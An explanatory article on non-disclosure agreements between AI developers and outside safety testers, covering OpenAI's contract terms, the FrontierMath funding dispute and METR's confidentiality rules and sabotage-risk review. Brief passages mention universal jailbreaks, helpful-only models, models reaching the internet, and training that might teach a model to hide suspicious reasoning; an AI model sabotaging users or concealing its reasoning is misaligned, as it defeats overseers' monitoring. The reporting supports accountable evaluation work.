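# Non-disclosure agreements between AI companies and outside safety organisations

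## What the agreements cover and why AI companies ask for them

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a party promises not to reveal information that the contract defines as confidential. Companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, sign NDAs with outside safety organisations that measure or review the risks of those models, including non-profits, commercial testing firms and government institutes. Much of these organisations' work is pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, which requires the developer's permission. In return, developers often require the testers to keep certain information secret, which can include what they found, how much they earned and, in some cases, whether they worked with the developer at all.

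Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the practice first-hand but also have an interest in better terms.

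### The parts of an NDA

An NDA must first define what counts as confidential. The UK government's *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015) describes a narrow version that protects only recorded information marked "confidential" and a wider one that also covers what people say in meetings. It advises the party sharing the information to state narrowly what it may be used for, such as evaluating an idea, because that party can broaden the purpose later but cannot narrow it.

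OpenAI's definition of confidential information is wider still. The appendix to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains what OpenAI calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The definition covers the information a tester receives about OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's own work product, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". For safety testing, the work product matters most. Unlike a manufacturer asked to keep a firm's designs confidential, the tester must also keep quiet about what it discovers for itself. If an evaluator finds that a model can plan a network intrusion, that result is OpenAI's confidential information, even if OpenAI did not already know it.

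Such promises normally exempt information that was never secret. OpenAI's excerpts exempt information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that a third party rightfully shared. One excerpt also exempts information that the tester's staff developed independently. It allows disclosures required by law or court order if the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Apart from the one for legally required disclosures, these exceptions give little help to a tester who wants to publish a finding about an unreleased model, because the finding is not public, the tester did not have it before, and nobody can reproduce it independently while OpenAI is the only supplier of the model.

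The duty of confidentiality varies in length. According to the UK guidance, three or five years is common, some know-how can stay confidential forever, and nobody can enforce an NDA over information that has become public. One of OpenAI's excerpts limits the duty to two years from disclosure, except for trade secrets, which are protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is short by commercial standards but long in AI, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 by July 2026. The limit may not apply to paid testers. The excerpt containing it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", while the excerpt that makes work product confidential refers to a "Supplier", so the two probably come from different contracts.

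A separate clause lets a supplier use its work for research or academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without prior written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. This last condition is publication approval, a developer's right to review a report and refuse or change it before it appears. OpenAI defines a "non-public model" by its release status on the date when the tester proposes to publish, so a launch removes one obstacle but not the need for approval. The definition also includes "versions and snapshots" that the public never received, which testers often work on. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development) and models with fewer safeguards. Read literally, the clause lets a result from such a version stay confidential after the finished model is on sale. The excerpt for researchers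 is less restrictive, since it lets them publish results from the generally available version without approval.

If one party breaks the agreement, the other can sue. Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreements Shield Buyers and Sellers in M&A Deals* (2025), which concerns contracts between companies, lists two main remedies: an injunction (a court order to stop the disclosure) and damages. Thomson Reuters' account of employee NDAs adds separate claims, such as misappropriation of trade secrets.

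### Agreements that hide themselves

When a contract's terms are confidential, the signatory cannot reveal what the contract forbids it to say. *Using non-disclosure agreements*, guidance from Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes, distinguishes two forms of this confidentiality. In the milder form, the parties to a settlement keep the sum and other terms secret but may tell people that they made an agreement. In the stricter form, they also conceal that an agreement exists.

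The best-known example in AI involved employees. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company. The 2024 forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the key wording, under which the employee would "now and forever" keep the terms and the settlement amount "completely confidential". Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that even acknowledging the NDA's existence violated it, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's website. The quoted sentence from the agreement mentions only the terms and the amount, but the promise not to criticise OpenAI was itself one of the terms, so anyone who revealed that promise would have disclosed a term.

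The public could therefore mistake silence for contentment. By the post's count, more than 500 people might have signed, and five of them had publicly reported being released. One former employee explained in the comments why five might be too low. OpenAI had released this person from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the duty to keep the ban secret, and they spoke up only after asking the company's HR department for permission.

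Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most past employees from the ban, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). NBC Los Angeles carried a CNBC report in which a company spokesperson apologised.

Contracts with safety organisations differ from these exit agreements. OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned, whereas a testing firm bargains over future access and payment. The exit agreements also prohibited criticism based on public facts. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with testers contain no such ban, though the full agreements might. The absence of a ban may not matter much. Beth Barnes, who signed the exit agreement and later led research at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ranked ordinary confidentiality among the biggest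 forces holding back criticism of AI companies. She argued in the comments on the post that an NDA already rules out any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a ban on disparagement additionally blocks only the criticism that any outsider could make.

In Britain, as Acas explains, no NDA can stop a worker from whistleblowing. That protection belongs to individual workers, so a testing organisation that signs a contract in its own name cannot assume it is protected too.

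### Five things a developer can keep secret

Non-disclosure agreements vary widely on five separate points, and a contract may be strict on one and relaxed on another.

1. The relationship. Outsiders do not know that the developer and the organisation work together at all, as was for a time the case with the funder of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.
2. The terms. Outsiders know of the relationship but not what the parties agreed about payment, ownership of the work and the right to publish.
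3. The access. Outsiders do not know which version of the model the testers used, for how long, with or without safeguards, or which internal documents they saw.
4. The findings. Outsiders do not learn the results, or they get a version from which the developer has removed some of them.
5. The absence of access. Outsiders do not learn that an organisation asked to test a model and got nothing, or that a developer withdrew from an assessment halfway.

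OpenAI is fairly open about its work with outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire on companies' safety practices, gave companies the option of answering that they had used outside testers but preferred not to identify them. OpenAI named its testers, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes. It has also described in general terms the access it gave them for GPT-5, which for several organisations included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI has not published the amounts it pays, but its published policy is to offer compensation to all third-party assessors, some of whom decline it, and no payment depends on the results.

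Lack of access is the hardest of the five to notice because it leaves no document. When a new model comes out and a well-known tester publishes nothing about it, outsiders can't tell whether the tester was busy, the developer refused access, or a finished report is waiting for approval.

### The developers' reasons

There are good general reasons for confidentiality, and people who want much more outside scrutiny accept them. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and often should remain so. They point out that companies routinely show sensitive material, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (specialists a company hires to break into its own systems). Without an NDA, a developer can protect itself simply by sharing nothing. On this view, confidentiality makes deep access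 possible, and a tester who refused every NDA would end up testing only what any customer can buy.

That settles whether there should be an NDA. What it should cover, and for how long, depends on the particular reason.

A developer that gives testers a model weeks before launch has good reason to keep rivals from learning what the model can do or when it will arrive. News that a laboratory specialising in biological risks has started work could be enough to reveal that a launch is near. Before launch, this reason can therefore justify keeping nearly everything confidential: the findings, the access, the testers' involvement with that model, and also the absence of access, since a tester who complains of being refused a model reveals that it exists. Almost all of this justification lapses on launch day. The main exception is for versions that the developer never released, where a result might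 reveal research the company still intends to use. But if testers saw dangerous behaviour in an early version, the public has an obvious interest in knowing whether the released one behaves the same way, and protecting a launch date does not justify withholding that information.

Trade secrets stay sensitive for longer, because what testers learn from reading a model's reasoning or reviewing how a company trained it may still be valuable to competitors after launch. Redaction, which removes specific confidential facts from an otherwise published report, is the appropriate protection. For example, a tester can report that a model tried to deceive its overseers in a certain share of trials without revealing how the company trained it. Sometimes the evidence for a conclusion is itself the secret, and readers have to take the tester's word for it. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose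 that auditors publish a summarised or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, sometimes, to regulators.

Two reasons for confidentiality, protecting security and containing hazardous findings, concern people who might misuse the information. Some testers work with what OpenAI calls helpful-only models, which answer any request, harmful or not. Knowing who holds such a model, and on which servers, would help an attacker. Testers' own systems can also have flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular, a security-testing firm, had let models reach the public internet. These risks are a reason to keep the technical details of access private, at least while the access lasts, but a weak reason to hide the testers' names, which OpenAI itself publishes.

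Publishing hazardous findings could help people do harm. A universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, is useful to anyone who wants help with a biological weapon. Secrecy makes sense until the developer has fixed the weakness, and longer if the same method works on other companies' models. It may never be safe to publish the dangerous biological answers themselves. This reason can therefore justify permanent secrecy, but only about a few details. A developer could tell the public that testers broke its safeguards four times, and how serious each break was, without releasing the prompts. Security researchers have long distrusted broader secrecy. When OpenAI opened a reward scheme for ordinary software flaws in 2023 and forbade participants to disclose them publicly, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told TechTarget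 that the requirement was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. According to TechTarget, security researchers commonly complain that NDAs let companies fix flaws without proper disclosure.

OpenAI's 2025 post does not list legal exposure among its reasons, but any company lawyer would think of it. A tester's draft might state that a model could help somebody make a pathogen. If harm follows, that sentence becomes evidence against the developer, even if the tester overstated the danger. A company that expects this may commission fewer tests or ask gentler questions, which leaves everybody worse off. But the fear of lawsuits has no natural end and is greatest for the findings the public most needs, so a company that treated it as a ground for secrecy would withhold bad results permanently and release good ones. It is a better argument for changing the rules on liability.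 Brundage and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing from legal action.

AI companies want control of publicity partly out of vanity, but also because a wrong number in a report on launch day can spread worldwide before anyone corrects it, and outside teams with a few weeks of access do make mistakes. OpenAI states that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. However, the excerpt on publication from its contract requires written approval and lists no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, so the tester depends on the company to use a broad power narrowly. A period for comments, or a right to print a reply beside the report, would deal with errors just as well. Brundage and colleagues ask for something similar, a structured chance for companies to correct facts without undue influence on the conclusions.

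None of this does much to justify keeping the terms secret. A developer that negotiates with several testers may not want each to know what the others charge, but that ordinary commercial reason for keeping the amounts private doesn't apply to terms about who may veto a report. OpenAI weakened the case for secrecy when it published its clauses on confidentiality and publication. The testers who signed those clauses could not publish them, because they had to keep the terms confidential.

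### Published terms for individual testers

Developers also recruit individuals. OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, which would probe its models for weaknesses, and took applications until December 2023. It told applicants that they would work under an NDA and that projects could remain confidential "for an indefinite period". It paid members for their time, which could be as little as five hours a year, and let them publish their own research. OpenAI noted that it had published many earlier findings in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release, but the decision to publish was OpenAI's.

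The later terms cover narrower work and are at least as strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and repeated the secrecy clause word for word. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but still required accepted applicants to sign an NDA.

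There has been some change for organisations, mainly the excerpts of November 2025. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asked evaluators to report in detail what they tested, with what budget and with what checks, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but published no new contract wording. The secrecy rule for individuals has barely changed since 2023. The danger of a working jailbreak explains why OpenAI wants prompts and answers kept secret, but not why the rule also covers "communications". Read literally, that word also stops a tester from publishing an exchange in which OpenAI rejected a reported flaw or declined to pay for it.

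## Epoch AI and the hidden funder of a mathematics benchmark

Epoch AI is a non-profit that researches trends in artificial intelligence. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of hundreds of hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had written for it. Epoch kept almost all the problems unpublished, because a model trained on a problem and its answer could later repeat the answer without being able to work it out. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and had a right to see most of the solutions.

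### From the announcement to the apology

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, describes how OpenAI came to fund the benchmark. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement, did not get it in time, and launched the benchmark without naming its funder.

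Permission came just before 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. OpenAI's chart showed o3 solving 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the previous best, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Hours before the presentation, Epoch uploaded a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from the added line whether the support was money, computing credits or advice, or that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

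OpenAI's access to the benchmark became public in January because a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety post. The contractor wrote that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The official account followed within days. The benchmark had been public for about six weeks before its funder was named, and for more than ten weeks before the funder's access was disclosed.

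### The terms

Epoch's official account and Besiroglu's comment together give the main terms.

- OpenAI owns the 300 problems and can read the statements and the solutions, except for a holdout set, a group of problems that Epoch keeps back for independent testing.
- The holdout set, which Epoch was still finishing in January 2025, would have 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and would receive the statements, but not the solutions.
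- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It may not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- OpenAI agreed not to train its models on the material. This agreement was only verbal.

Epoch had more freedom to publish than OpenAI's safety testers, whose contracts require the company's approval before a report appears. OpenAI had no veto over the scores Epoch measured. It had a contractual right to stay anonymous, but its promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. That promise mattered far more to anyone trying to judge a score, and Epoch's official account omits it.

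Forum readers urged Epoch to get OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise, and developers often train on test material without noticing. Another reader answered that a written commitment would at least expose OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach. Both are probably right, since a contract would deter deliberate training on the problems but do little to prevent accidental training.

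### How the access affected the o3 result

People who saw scores jump from 2% to 25% in December 2024 thought no AI company had seen the test. Ars Technica had reported in November that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train against them.

A developer with access to a benchmark can benefit from it without training on the answers. It can write practice problems modelled on the real ones, or run each experimental version of a model on the benchmark and keep whichever does best. The second method gradually fits the model to the test even if no test question enters the training data. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered training but did not mention this method. Exclusive access increases the advantage, because OpenAI can measure its progress on FrontierMath as often as it likes while its rivals wait for Epoch to test them.

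Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied all of this in statements collected by an Effective Altruism Forum user who posts as bruce. McAleese said that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 (o3's predecessor) or o3, and had not trained on anything derived from the problems or inspired by them. He also said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

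If OpenAI's denial is accurate, it resolves every concern above about o3. The dates are at least consistent with it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on its testing methods, indicates that OpenAI may have used a 180-problem version dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the launch. But the denial doesn't cover any model after o3, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word.

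Epoch was in a similar position. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout set that it was still developing. Besiroglu's first comment had described the set as already allowing Epoch to verify results independently, so readers briefly relied on a safeguard that did not yet exist.

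Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry's claims, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and that OpenAI had designed it to make o3 look closer to human-level AI than it was. The known facts don't establish that motive, but the chart did put two rather different measurements side by side. Epoch produced the figure of under 2%, while OpenAI produced the 25.2% itself, on problems it owned and without Epoch's involvement. Epoch's own later tests gave different results from OpenAI's, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. None of these would be cheating, but a reader who knew who owned the benchmark would have had good reason to ask about them in December. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, still calls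 the result "somewhat controversial".

### Whether the holdout set was enough

Glazer had promised to test o3 "with OAI having zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and said the test would be "airtight", Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. The test described in the official account was weaker, because OpenAI would receive the problem statements. The economist Paul Romer focused on this difference in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others, or even the same people, to solve them too. Rivals could not prepare this way, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written consent to show them the questions.

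Romer was right that a company holding the questions has had prior exposure to them. The distinction between withholding the questions and withholding only the solutions is easily lost, and *Thinking Machines* simply describes the 50 problems as a holdout that Epoch retained. How much the distinction matters depends on what one suspects OpenAI of. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from picking up the answers by accident, but it would not stop a company willing to commission 50 solutions in order to cheat.

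According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, which has 48 private problems. It has the statements and solutions for 28 of these, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20.

This split makes it possible to check whether access helps, since OpenAI's models should then score higher on the problems whose solutions the company holds. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those problems and 42% on the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. The held-out Tier 4 problems may simply be easier, so these figures can't rule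 out some benefit from access, but they are hard to reconcile with a company training on its copy of the answers. They also concern models later than o3, so they can't settle what happened with that model.

### Which silences the contract required

Besiroglu's comment and Epoch AI's official account differ on how much the contract forbade. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI states that it could have told contributors all along that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

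The two versions are consistent if "funding source" meant only OpenAI's name. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, without saying which one. Epoch could hardly have told them this if its contract had banned any mention of a sponsor. On that reading, the omissions divide as follows.

| What Epoch did not say | To whom | Until when | Contract or choice |
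|---|---|---|---|
| That OpenAI was the funder | The public | 20 December 2024 | Contract |
| That an AI company was the funder | Many of the contributors | December 2024 or January 2025 | Epoch's choice |
| That OpenAI was the funder | The contributors | 20 December 2024, or January 2025 for those who missed the paper's new line | Probably contract at first, then Epoch's choice |
| That OpenAI owned the problems and could read them | The public and the contributors | January 2025 | Contract at first, by Besiroglu's account, then apparently Epoch's choice |

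Epoch's silence about access after 20 December is the hardest to excuse. Epoch admits that it did not explain the ownership and access arrangements when it announced the partnership, and it does not claim that the contract prevented it from doing so. OpenAI may have given Epoch permission only to name it. But Epoch published the terms within days of the complaint, so either it needed no further permission or OpenAI granted that permission quickly when asked.

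Epoch also had some choice about the silence that the contract did require. It signed the contract, and it launched the benchmark when it could have waited for an answer to its request for permission. It might also have written in the November paper that an unnamed AI company had funded the work, though neither account makes clear whether the contract allowed Epoch to say that publicly. Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

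Neither version gives OpenAI's reason for wanting anonymity. Protecting a launch, usually a developer's best argument for secrecy, is a weak explanation here, because competitors would have learned little about o3 from the news that OpenAI had bought some mathematics problems. FrontierMath gained a reputation as an independent test in its first six weeks, and OpenAI then announced a record on it.

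### What the mathematicians knew

The contributors had signed NDAs of their own, which covered only the problems, according to The Decoder. Epoch told them not to email the problems or type them into online editors such as Overleaf, in case they leaked. Most contributors believed that the material would stay private and that only Epoch would use it, according to the contractor's post, but an AI company owned the questions.

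It is unclear how many contributors were misled. The forum post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggested that some might have refused to take part had they known about the funding and the exclusive access. One contributor replied that an industry sponsor had been obvious from the start "reading between the lines", with OpenAI the natural guess. This person had worried that the project advanced AI capabilities too much relative to its benefit for safety, and had drafted an email withdrawing, but never sent it and was later glad to have stayed. Their case still supports the complaint, because if a guess about the sponsor brought one mathematician close to leaving, others might well have left had Epoch told them outright.

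The contributors were wronged whether or not o3's score was sound. Some of them wanted to help the public measure AI and would not knowingly have helped one company improve its models. The critics on LessWrong also pointed out that many people would charge a non-profit funded mainly by donations less than they would charge OpenAI.

### Epoch's disclosures since January 2025

In its official account, Epoch promised to give contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly without being asked. The promise of public disclosure is easier to check, and Epoch has largely kept it.

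Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's role alongside its FrontierMath results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of several models, states beside GPT-5 Pro's results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected version of June 2026, repeats that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. A project page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, gives less detail, describing the project only as "supported by OpenAI", which is close to the uninformative wording used in December 2024.

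Epoch's work for other companies has been more open from the start. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch disclosed both facts, said it had signed no NDA, and published a score of 2% on Tier 4. In 2026 it tested a Google system for mathematical research, which solved 23 of 48 problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) explains that Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. OpenAI's o3 result did not have these safeguards.

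The biggest change is who owns the tests. In July 2026 Epoch launched a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer works. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the collection, that anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A company with the verifiers can check its models' attempts as often as it likes, so buying access may still give it an advantage. This time, readers could take that possible advantage into account from launch, and competitors could buy the same access.

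Epoch AI's *Our Funding* commits the organisation to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreement with industry, but lets it omit engagements worth less than $30,000. The page lists company engagements by year, without dates or amounts, so readers cannot tell from it how soon Epoch disclosed each one. It also does not state how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. One forum user, working from Epoch's job advertisements, guessed that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

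The same list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026. That year, Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch didn't mention an audit for OpenAI in its May notice of the review or its June record of the changes, and the list doesn't describe the work. The audit may have been routine, but corrections to a benchmark can change every company's score, and readers would want to know what part the funder played in them.

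It is harder to tell whether Epoch has kept its promise to contributors, because that depends on what Epoch tells mathematicians before they agree to write a problem. A mathematician joining the project today can at least look up OpenAI's role on Epoch's website, which wasn't possible in the autumn of 2024.

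## METR: from tests under NDA to published principles

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began with no right to publish what it found when testing GPT-4, although OpenAI publicly named it as a tester. Epoch AI had almost the reverse arrangement, in which it could publish every score it measured but could not name its funder.

### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

When METR tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023, it was a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It looked for signs that a model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help.

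OpenAI acknowledged the limits of this work in GPT-4's system card. ARC had access to several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further on examples of its own choosing). It never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

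A careful reader of the system card could therefore see how little the tests proved, but the contract was less visible. In a later clarification on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, METR said that the work "was all under NDA" and that it had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs". There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect a decision to release a model. METR described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to call them audits.

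METR published an account of the tests, dated 17 March 2023 in *Featured Research*, its list of assessments. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, explained in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the team worked under NDA and could then ask the companies for permission to publish related research. The public therefore saw only what the companies had agreed to release, and outsiders could not check whether either company had suppressed a worrying result, though nothing suggests that either did.

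Readers in 2023 also knew little about the testers' own ties to OpenAI. Barnes had left the company in the summer of 2022 with equity, and had signed its secret exit agreement. She told AXRP that she sold all the equity in 2023, so she may still have held some while her team was testing GPT-4. She also said she had pledged to donate 80% of it, which greatly reduced what she stood to gain, but anyone weighing an outside test of an OpenAI model would still have wanted to know about the equity and the agreement.

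### What outsiders believed about METR's access

By 2024 many people in AI safety thought that METR had continuing relationships with the big developers and routinely saw their models before release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety practices, wrote a LessWrong post to correct them. He knew of pre-deployment tests by METR in the first half of 2023 but of no special access since. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Barnes about the post. He summarised it as arguing that METR did not do third-party evaluations and had never really claimed to, and that it was unclear why people believed it did.

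The mistake mattered because someone who believed that METR checked every major model could take the lack of a warning as a sign that a model had passed. For example, METR's list contains no assessment of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. As far as anyone outside knew, METR had never tested Claude 3 before release.

Stein-Perlman's correction also had a weakness, because he could only work from public evidence. Barnes told AXRP that developers had given METR various kinds of help, including credits, fine-tuning access and early models that it used for purposes other than pre-deployment evaluation. She added, "I can't necessarily talk about all the things we've done." Stein-Perlman may well have been right that METR had no continuing role as a tester, but METR could have had more early access than the public record showed. Because these relationships were confidential, both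 he and the people he was correcting had to guess at what they involved.

Barnes was puzzled by the confusion, and she had some reason to be. METR had told *Time* magazine that its work consisted of research collaborations, not audits, and OpenAI had listed the limits on access in its system card. But readers can't learn from a general disclaimer whether METR has seen a particular model. Barnes said in the interview that until evaluators have guaranteed access and permission to disclose something about the results, "no one should consider us to be doing this ...".

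### How METR keeps a secret

In February 2026 METR described the confidentiality rules it had developed over the years. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, which only a few named staff may see. The levels cover METR's relationships with developers, its policy work, its funding and its access to models. Staff begin the name of each document and chat channel with its level, so nobody has to remember what is secret.

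When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on that evaluation may send the model prompts or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open. They use the codename even with people who already know which model it is, and they normally call its developer "the playful-panda lab". METR treats the model's capabilities, its developer and the timing of the evaluation as some of its most restricted information.

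New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It warns staff about meeting titles shown on screens outside meeting rooms, and about public prediction markets, where a forecast could reveal inside knowledge. METR's list of announcements, *Updates*, records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

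The rules also limit what staff may say about AI companies. Their comments must be based only on public information and should be specific rather than sweeping. An employee may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model did better than another on METR's published tests. Outside official communications, the employee should not claim that no lab has a model that comes close to being able to do a certain task. If METR had just watched an unreleased model do the task, the claim would be false. And if staff made such claims only when they were true, listeners could infer from a sudden refusal to repeat one that something had changed.

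A similar problem explains METR's least obvious warning, which is against confirming that it does *not* have access to something. A journalist might learn that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four developers, A, B, C and D, but have no idea which. If a METR employee truthfully denies having a model from A, the chance for each of the others rises from a quarter to a third. After further denials about B and C, only D is left, and the employee has revealed METR's partner without naming it.

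If the employee refused to comment only on D, the refusal would reveal that the answer is yes. The employee therefore has to refuse in all four cases, including the three with nothing to hide. This protects D, but it also protects any company that turned down METR's request for access. A METR employee who followed this rule in 2024 could not have settled the argument over Stein-Perlman's post by listing the models METR had not seen.

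Most of the reason for this silence no longer applies once a model launches, but METR's published summary of its rules sets no general date after which staff may confirm that METR lacked access. When METR did test a model, a published report usually shows that it had access.

### Publication approval and redaction in the Anthropic reviews

METR's publishing rights are clearest in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might deliberately undermine its users. METR agreed that this risk was low.

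Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full report in August 2025, along with the version it planned to publish, and asked the team to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed the company's interest in secrecy, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one where the text was missing, and METR found them justified on balance.

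This arrangement gives readers a check that ordinary redacted documents lack, because METR has read the missing passages and may say publicly whether they matter. METR also had some influence on the redactions. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about the differences in capability between certain models. Anthropic added some details and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods. The estimate itself stayed private, with METR's agreement.

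METR also asked Anthropic to complete what it called an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had penalised the model during training for writing down suspicious reasoning, since a model trained that way might learn to reason suspiciously without writing it down. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information about this in another system card. If METR had accepted the original answer, readers would have had no way to notice that the report they were given was wrong on a point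 important to its argument. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had managed only one such interview by the time of publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it.

Anthropic had to clear the review before publication because the two organisations had a mutual NDA. METR disclosed this in an appendix, where it called the requirement reasonable given what Anthropic had shown it and reported that Anthropic made no changes. According to METR, the clearance was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. But this limit rested on "an informal understanding", which would be weak protection if a company objected to a conclusion. The disclosure was still an improvement on 2023, because readers learned of Anthropic's power over the text from the review itself.

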